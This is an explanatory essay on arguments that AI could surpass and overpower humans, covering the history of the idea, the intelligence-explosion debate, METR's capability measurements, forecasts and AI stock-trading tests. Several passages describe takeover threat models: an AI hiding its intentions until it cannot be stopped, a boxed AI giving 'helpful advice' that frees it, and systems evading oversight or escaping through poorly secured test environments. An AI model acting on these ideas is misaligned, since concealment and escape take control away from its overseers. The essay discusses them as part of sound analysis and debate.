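# Arguments that artificial intelligence could surpass and overpower humans

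## Who makes the argument and what it claims

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could surpass humans and take power from them is older than the electronic computer. One of its best-known statements is *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which four scientists published in the British newspaper The Independent in 2014. They were Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*; and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, prompted the article, and the four worried that people would dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction.

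They began by arguing that no law of nature stops particles from forming an arrangement that computes better than a human brain. They then took up the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. One could imagine such technology, they wrote, "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" and producing weapons that people "cannot even understand". They argued that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

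That list is a list of things one can imagine. Hawking and colleagues put no probability on any of them, and they did not explain why a machine with such abilities would turn them on its makers. They also expected great benefits, perhaps an end to war, disease and poverty. Their request was for more research, which they thought hardly anyone was doing outside four non-profit institutes. (One of the four was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Hawking, Russell and Tegmark advised, according to the centre's own notice of the article under its other title, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*.)

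### Basic terms

Much of the present debate is about language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is an AI trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes rules for what the model should reply. Developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict the next piece of a text. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Heise (2026), in *AI Safety Report 2026*, describes "post-training" as refining a model for specific tasks after this main training. Developers choose the data and the scoring, and they test the resulting model to find out how it behaves.

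An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by planning, using tools and reacting to results. While a chatbot can explain an error in a program, an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs it, reads the new error and tries again. The journalist Jesse Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* (2026) that many programmers now mostly supervise agents. Agents can also start other agents to help with a task.

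Superintelligence means an AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for technology that can do whatever humans can. In autumn 2026, President Trump ordered that all AI be called "Super Intelligence", or SI, so "SI" in recent American writing often means ordinary AI. Talking Points Memo, in *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*, objects that the new name makes a dangerous goal sound normal.

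An AI is aligned when its goals match what its makers intend, and misaligned when they do not. A "goal" here means the outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, and the term does not imply that the system has feelings. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. This would bring disempowerment, meaning that humans could no longer decide what happens to them, whether or not anyone died.

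### From Butler to Yudkowsky and Soares

On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by the young Samuel Butler, later a novelist. Butler applied the theory of evolution to machines, with usefulness to humans in place of natural selection, and concluded that people were building their own successors. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler's machines have "no evil passions", and they treat people well because they need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. Butler ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of it. The letter's lasting contribution is the idea that machines could gain supremacy through human dependence on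 them, without attacking anyone. Osborne records in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler reworked the letter as "The Book of the Machines", part of the 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler's *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Turing extrapolated from computers, whereas Butler had used steam engines and watches. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He said little about how this would happen.

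Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained how people could lose control of machines they had made. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he described programs that learned checkers from the record of past games and could outplay their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours. Machines can also act faster than people can follow, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until the damage is done. And a machine carries out its given purpose literally. A bottle factory set to maximise output can ruin its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that it should have stopped. A machine that learned strategy from war games, under rules that do not match what a country really wants, might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. If people cannot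 step in once the machine has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". His argument requires only a fast machine with a badly chosen purpose, not one cleverer than a human.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) added a date to the argument and a reason why nobody would stop. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. Governments might be terrified of it and still press on, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage that a rival would otherwise take. Vinge also doubted that people could keep such a machine locked up. If it thought a million times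 faster than its jailers, then over years of its own time it would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He was no more hopeful about building strict rules into the machine, because the rules would make it less able and competition would favour the version without them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these scattered warnings into a systematic case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine could seek power without craving it as some people do, because power is useful for almost any goal, and that a capable machine might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Russell, himself an AI researcher, returned to Wiener's problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that engineers stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective and instead build ones that remain uncertain about what people want, and so have reason to accept correction.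 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the bleakest conclusion, which became the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The word "doomer"

Opponents coined the name "AI doomers", according to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. The essay says the group called its subject "AI safety" until outsiders took over the phrase, then switched to "AI alignment", which outsiders also took over. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which others were unlikely to take over, but it did not catch on.

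Two groups of critics use the label "doomer" to mean nearly opposite things. People who want AI to advance faster use it for someone whose fears hold the technology back. David Sacks, as the Trump administration's AI adviser, declared in 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Critics on the left complain that doomsaying flatters the industry. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, applies the word to company executives who grow rich while talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) similarly groups "boosters or doomers" because both proclaim how powerful the technology is. Neither complaint bears on whether the argument is sound, since executives can gain from a warning even if it is true.

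Many people who are called "doomers" dislike the label. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an excerpt from a magazine feature based on interviews with 20 people in the field, reports that many prefer to call themselves advocates of AI safety. Its interviewees include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. They also object to being caricatured as people who constantly announce that the end is near. Russell told the interviewer that the case "isn't about imminence". Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, told an interviewer "I get very angry when people call me a doomer". Amodei is building the technology and says his father's death made him want to see its benefits soon. *Some reasons to not say doomer* argues that the word turns a belief based on evidence into an identity, which people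 find harder to change. Still, some have adopted the name, and *The doomer delusion* (2026), a hostile column in The Blaze, says they wear it proudly.

People called doomers also disagree widely about the odds, or "p(doom)", the probability of doom. *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates those who think extinction highly probable from those who think it plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if somebody builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control one. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Others call for caution without giving a figure, as the four scientists did in 2014 and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did in 2026. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang says that people could lose control of self-improving AI, but that a good outcome is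 possible if the industry changes course.

These positions do not determine what a person wants done. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent may want AI development halted as much as someone who puts it at 95 percent, because they find a 10 percent chance of everyone dying intolerable.

### Four claims

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, whose critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, complain that those critics have no standard argument and no single text to answer. The complaint is fair. But most versions of the argument for an AI takeover depend on the same four claims:

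1. Machines can surpass humans in intelligence.
2. They can do so in fields that confer power, such as finance, research, persuasion and weapons.
3. They may have goals that set them against humans.
4. They could then prevail.

If all four hold, an AI takeover could happen. The people in the debate differ mainly in how much stronger than "could" they would make the claim. The argument in the 2014 article requires only "can" and "may", while Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires something close to "will" at every step.

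Denying any one of the claims blocks the conclusion. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the very idea of surpassing humans. In the open letter that Scott Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to all-knowing machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, a blogger, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that the argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. This answers the point about a single quantity but is weaker against the point about experiment, which applies more directly to the fields that confer power. A machine might reason better than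 any human and still have to wait months for a laboratory result.

Other sceptics reject a later step in the argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun accepts that machines will become very capable but sees no reason why they would have a drive to preserve themselves or take control, unless someone built it in. Others accept that a machine might have hostile goals but reply that people could cut its power. Shapira (2026), in *Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?*, presents the case as a railway line with eleven stops where doubters can get off. Most of the stops are objections to one of the four claims. Doubters who get off at "AI can't go far beyond human intelligence" reject the claim that machines can surpass people, and those who get off at "intelligence yields moral goodness" reject the claim that machines' goals would clash with human ones.

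The same structure limits how confident anyone can be in the whole. Write A, B, C and D for the four claims. The probability that all are true is

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C).

Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps are true, arrives at about 41 percent for all four together. If one step drops to 10 percent and the others stay at 80, the total falls to about 5 percent. If machines far surpass humans in every field that confers power, it is easier to believe that they would prevail. A person who assigned each step a low probability separately and multiplied would therefore get too low a total.

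Some reasons for concern remain even if this argument is blocked. In Butler's account, machines displace humans without wishing them harm, and the humans eventually stop objecting, so they are disempowered without a takeover in the strict sense. Wiener's war machine could destroy a country even if it were less intelligent than the people who switched it on.

None of the four claims involves hatred. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes the danger of misalignment as systems acting without authorisation or evading oversight, with no malicious intent, though it also quotes a security researcher, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who calls the arguments "sci-fi". The argument doesn't depend on an army of robots either. Someone can gain power in markets, laboratories and the offices of political leaders by using words and money, both of which a machine can send over the internet.

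The argument does not require machines to be conscious, though it is easy to think it does. The Dossier's *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist* attributes to doomers a belief in increasingly sentient machines, and answers that software has no independent desire for freedom. A chess program has no desires either, but it still captures a piece that stands in the way of checkmate. A system's goals can conflict with ours if it chooses actions by their results and the results that suit it don't suit us. The article makes a stronger practical point, that test systems which reached the outside world did so through badly secured test environments. Whether a machine could overpower humans depends partly on what it can access.

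## Whether machines can exceed human intelligence, and how fast

Hawking and colleagues addressed the first of the four claims, that machines can surpass humans in intelligence, in a single sentence about the laws of nature. The claim needs more support, because someone can accept that a superhuman machine is physically possible and still think that nobody will build one for centuries, or that progress will become very slow soon after one arrives.

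### The possibility argument

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Human thinking is the work of a physical organ, the brain.
2. No physical law makes the brain the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking.
3. The brain works under limits that machines can escape.
4. People can find and build one of the better arrangements.

Few scientists deny that machines could exceed human intelligence. The physicist Roger Penrose came close in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), which argues that human mathematical insight depends on physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Even if Penrose is right, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same physics, so his objection applies only to ordinary computers.

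The second premise, that machines can exceed human intelligence, is hard to deny. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners survive and reproduce on a limited supply of food, and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. It is very unlikely that brains shaped by these constraints are as intelligent as anything physically possible. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) adds in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that cognitive ability varies widely among people and between species, and that machines already beat people at arithmetic and many games.

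The fourth premise is the weak one, because a design can be physically possible without anyone being able to find it. Fusion power stations are physically possible too, and engineers have been working on them since the 1950s. Evidence for the fourth premise has to come from what people have built so far.

### How brains and computers differ

For the third premise, Carlsmith lists the brain's limits. It has about 100 billion neurons, joined by between 100 trillion and a quadrillion connections. A neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, and its signals travel at most hundreds of metres a second. The brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull.

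Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares computers with the human brain. A processor can switch about two billion times a second, roughly ten million times the rate of a neuron. Light in an optical cable carries signals about a million times faster than a nerve does. A supercomputer can also be much larger than a brain, large enough to fill a warehouse. It doesn't tire after hours of work or decay within decades as a brain does, and its owners can edit its software, copy it and move information between copies.

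The first of those ratios is based on a processor's clock speed, which counts very simple steps. A language model needs billions of calculations to produce one word, while the brain's connections all work at the same time, so the ratio is not a forecast that machines will think ten million times faster than people. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives a more useful figure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the software tasks they complete.

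Speed is also different from quality. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. The brain also has an advantage in energy use, since a single chip of the kind used for AI can draw several hundred watts.

The ability to copy a model probably matters more than any of the speed figures. Each human expert takes decades to train, but once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, all with the same skills. So a machine only as good as one excellent engineer would give its owner a whole workforce of excellent engineers, which could be expanded by adding chips.

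### Many abilities, human text and the lack of a body

Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity. Carlsmith replies that the quality of a house also has many dimensions, yet a mansion can still be better than a shack. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a satirical paper by Ben Garfinkel, Tegmark and others, makes the same point by applying the standard objections against superhuman intelligence to size, and purports to prove that no machine can be larger than a human.

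But the reply works best for a machine that beats people on nearly every dimension, and today's machines don't. METR expects the length of task that AI can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work. Performance varies widely even within one company's research. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's account of its own use of coding agents, reports that agents working alone succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that machines will overtake us on a single day, but they could still do so one ability at a time in the fields that matter for power.

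Another objection is that a machine trained to predict human text can at best write like a human. One reply is that a model can do better than the people it learned from, because their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. Edwin Zhang and colleagues showed this on a small scale in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model only on chess games between players rated up to 1,000, about the level of a casual player. The model played at about 1,500 when it always chose the move it predicted as most likely.

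The other reply is that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Nothing in that procedure limits the model to human-level performance. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without training on any human games, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Language models trained in this way have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

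The argument that reinforcement learning can take machines beyond the limits of human text depends on how well their answers can be checked. A program can verify a proof or run code, but it can't verify a choice of research direction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that progress sped up on several measures at about the time developers released "reasoning" models, which they train heavily by reinforcement, in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Human text may therefore still limit machines in some areas, including parts of management, politics and science.

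The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human understanding depends on having a body and on practical know-how that nobody can write down as rules. He was attacking programs made of hand-written rules, and was largely right about them. Present systems learn know-how from examples instead. Whether they lack understanding in some deeper sense matters as little to the argument about power as whether they lack consciousness. The objection still applies to work that needs hands, such as running a laboratory or repairing a power line. Machines would need robots for that work, or people willing to do it for them.

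### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, gave a reason to expect rapid progress. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

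The word "unquestionably" is too strong. If each generation improves on the last by only half as much as the generation before did, the improvements continue forever but never add up to more than twice the first one. An explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next come faster, which depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

A simple model makes this exact. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. Let C be all the research done so far. Assume that

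A = C^r,

where r is a fixed number. It is the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. With r = 1.5, twice the research gives about 2.8 times the efficiency. With r = 0.7, it gives about 1.6 times. Now assume that AI does all the research, so that research speed is proportional to A: software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

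To double A, the researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the research now runs twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. That is about 21 percent less time at r = 1.5 and about 35 percent more at r = 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take the following times.

| Doubling of A | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
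|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 7.6 months | 12 months | 21.7 months |
| Fourth | 6 months | 12 months | 29.3 months |
| First ten together | 4.4 years | 10 years | 53.5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.5, any number of doublings would together take no more than about 4.8 times as long as the first. Real software cannot keep doubling forever, because it must eventually reach the best efficiency its chips allow. The model shows only that progress speeds up when r is above 1, until something else limits it, and slows down when r is below 1, even if machines do all the work.

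To estimate r, economists compare the growth of research effort in a field with the improvement in its software. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for programs that recognise images. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research, with a middle value of about 1.2. They thought it about 60 percent likely that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in one year. Their range includes values above and below the dividing line of 1, so the evidence does not settle whether the loop would speed up or die away.

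### Harder ideas and scarce chips

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that growth rarely keeps accelerating over many rounds, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect that AI progress will not accelerate this way. The best known is that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that the chip industry came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep improving at the same pace.

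Over the same four decades or so, the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still brought about five doublings in the number of components, so r in the model was about 5. Thorstad's argument holds only if ideas get harder to find fast enough to push r below 1. That may happen in AI software, since nobody expects software to match the record of chips, but the general observation that ideas get harder to find doesn't establish it.

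Thorstad's point about how much intelligence greater efficiency produces is harder to answer. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. A thousandfold rise in A might then produce only a modest rise in intelligence. The size of that rise depends heavily on the scale used, because a steady gain in chess rating means an exponential gain in the odds of beating a given opponent. Still, the model describes the efficiency of software, and it takes a further assumption to conclude that a machine would leave humans "far behind", as Good put it.

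The most active dispute is about bottlenecks. Testing ideas in AI research means training models, which requires chips. A company that had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before might find most of them waiting to run experiments. Any other step that machines don't speed up could also cause delays. A commenter discussing a post by METR's Thomas Kwa works through the extreme case, in which coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can substitute for the other half. Making coding instant would then at most double the researcher's output.

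Davidson has replied that better researchers need less computing power, because they choose more promising experiments, run them on a smaller scale and stop the failures early. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well one can replace the other. In their basic model, researchers could replace chips quite well. When they accounted for the need to run experiments close in size to the largest current models, researchers were a poor substitute for chips. The data are too limited to show which model is right.

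A survey in OpenAI's report asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. This suggests that they do not see chips as the only real limit on AI progress, although the trade was hypothetical.

### What the tests measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of general progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do more than a hundred tasks, and records how long they take. Each AI agent tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and takes the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The figure describes how hard the tasks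 are, but many people misread it as how long the AI can work alone.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, as METR (2026) confirmed with a larger set of tasks. It then grew faster. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about 10-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

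The numbers at the top of the range are uncertain. METR's older tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours because too few of them were that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes a model whose margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's standard of success half the time is low, that reliability is the main weakness of the models it tests, and that skill at software is not general intelligence. METR also publishes time horizons for 80 percent success, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and the human testers too few. A program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR accepts most of this and has found that agents do worse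 on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of a few hours in real work, whereas METR's test tasks suggest about a day. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that real ability lags far behind what the famous charts show, and that the gap is widening. The first conclusion seems right, but OpenAI's numbers also show real ability growing fast. In March its agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

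Models do worst on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One would expect this if reinforcement learning lifts models above human level only where a program can check the answer.

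ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to learn in an unfamiliar setting. The ARC Prize Foundation puts an AI into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the aim by acting. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the worlds, while the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. This rise took only eight months, although the foundation had designed the test to resist memorised knowledge. A full score shows only that a model can do what people can do in these small worlds.

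### AI doing AI research

Good's feedback loop begins when machines help design machines, and by late 2026 they do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised all of it. The estimate is open to doubt because Anthropic had its own models rate who had led each piece of work, and because it depends on how "led" is defined.

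An outside check followed in November. Anthropic let METR look at internal data and interview staff for 11 weeks, and the main evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines scores on many tests into one scale. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of doing the calculation gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

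METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It put the share due to AI at roughly 80 percent but said it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was speeding up the research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The index covers well-specified tasks, so it has the same limitation as the time horizon.

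Most of the help came from AI as an assistant, and AI systems had not yet completed a major piece of model training by themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the strongest internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave these informal polls little weight, but a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made a little over half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. The unassisted work would then limit the overall speed, which is the bottleneck argument.

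METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in chips, data or ideas in the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times as it learned more. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that there is no clear obstacle to full "recursive self-improvement", the current name for Good's loop. METR is more cautious and says it may have missed something important.

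An earlier METR experiment had much less dramatic results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR had six models work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Each AI could spend up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up the training by about 1 and 1.5 percent, respectively. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each percent, so $10,000 would have bought about 4 percent from people. Both models are now out of date, and volunteers had already found the easy improvements, but a mature field is where one would expect ideas to become harder to find.

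None of this measures r, because whatever the value of r, research speeds up as AI takes over a growing share of the work, just as it would if the company hired many more people. The effect of r will show only once AI does nearly everything. Progress will then keep accelerating if r is above 1, and the gains will fade if r is below 1. A doubling of pace at one company is consistent with both the early stage of an explosion and a large one-time boost.

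Anthropic has set a threshold meant to give early warning of this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the most closely watched forecasts. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. At the end of 2025 the group delayed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In February 2026 it judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting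 the AGI Timeline* (2026).

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its forecast dates earlier again. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the contributing authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029.

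The forecast combines trends like METR's with a model of how automation feeds back into research, then adjusts the output by judgement. Its main new evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. It therefore does not independently confirm METR's finding, and it has the same wide error bars. Mowshowitz is alarmed by the trend, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

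If a forecast moves back by years and then forward by years within twelve months, its date should be given little weight. The table of doublings shows why the date moves so much. When growth may be speeding itself up, a small change in the estimated rate shifts the end point from under five years to more than fifty.

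## Outsmarting financial markets

Financial markets come first in Hawking and colleagues' list, and they are hard to beat. Share prices result from trades by millions of people, many of whom have expert knowledge, fast computers and their own money at stake. Anyone who thinks a share is underpriced can buy it, which pushes the price up until it is no longer a bargain. To beat the market consistently, a machine would need better judgement than all these people combined. Success would also bring in money for computers, staff and influence.

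Business Standard notes that a majority of actively managed funds do worse than the broad market. A machine that fails to beat the market may therefore still be as good as a typical fund manager.

### Efficiency and alpha

A market is efficient when its prices already reflect the available information. Eugene Fama, the economist who gave the idea its standard form in 1970, concluded that nobody can expect to earn more than the normal reward for taking risks by trading on news that everyone else has also read. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz added in 1980 that no market can be perfectly efficient, because nobody would then pay for the research that makes prices accurate. People who find or interpret information better than others must therefore be able to make some profit, and the claim about AI is that machines could take that profit.

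Beating the market in one year does not prove skill. Alpha is the part of an investment return that comes from skill in choosing, and analysts find it by subtraction:

alpha = return − market part − style part

The market part is the market's return multiplied by the portfolio's beta, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The style part comes from favouring a common type of stock, such as those of small companies, fast-growing companies or recent winners. If the market returns 10 percent more than cash and a fund with a beta of 1.2 returns 15 percent more, the market part is 12 points. If the fund's preference for growth stocks added 4 points, its alpha is −1 point, even though it beat the market by 5 points.

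### Tests of trading agents

The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a public contest in which eight leading models, including Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, traded American technology stocks. Each model received $10,000 for each of four two-week competitions. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money. Given identical instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, but other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that the median model made money in only two.

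*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test and breaks the returns down by source. Ten models from ten companies traded the 300 large Chinese stocks of the CSI 300 index in a replay of the market from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers hid the dates and the names of the stocks, and gave the models only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. Five of the ten models earned more than the index, which rose 37 percent. The table shows the sources of four models' returns, in percentage points, averaged over repeated runs.

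| Model | Market | Style | Selection alpha | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Qwen made the most money, but all of it came from the market and from favouring certain investment styles. Claude was the only one of the ten models with positive selection alpha, at 0.2 points over more than two years.

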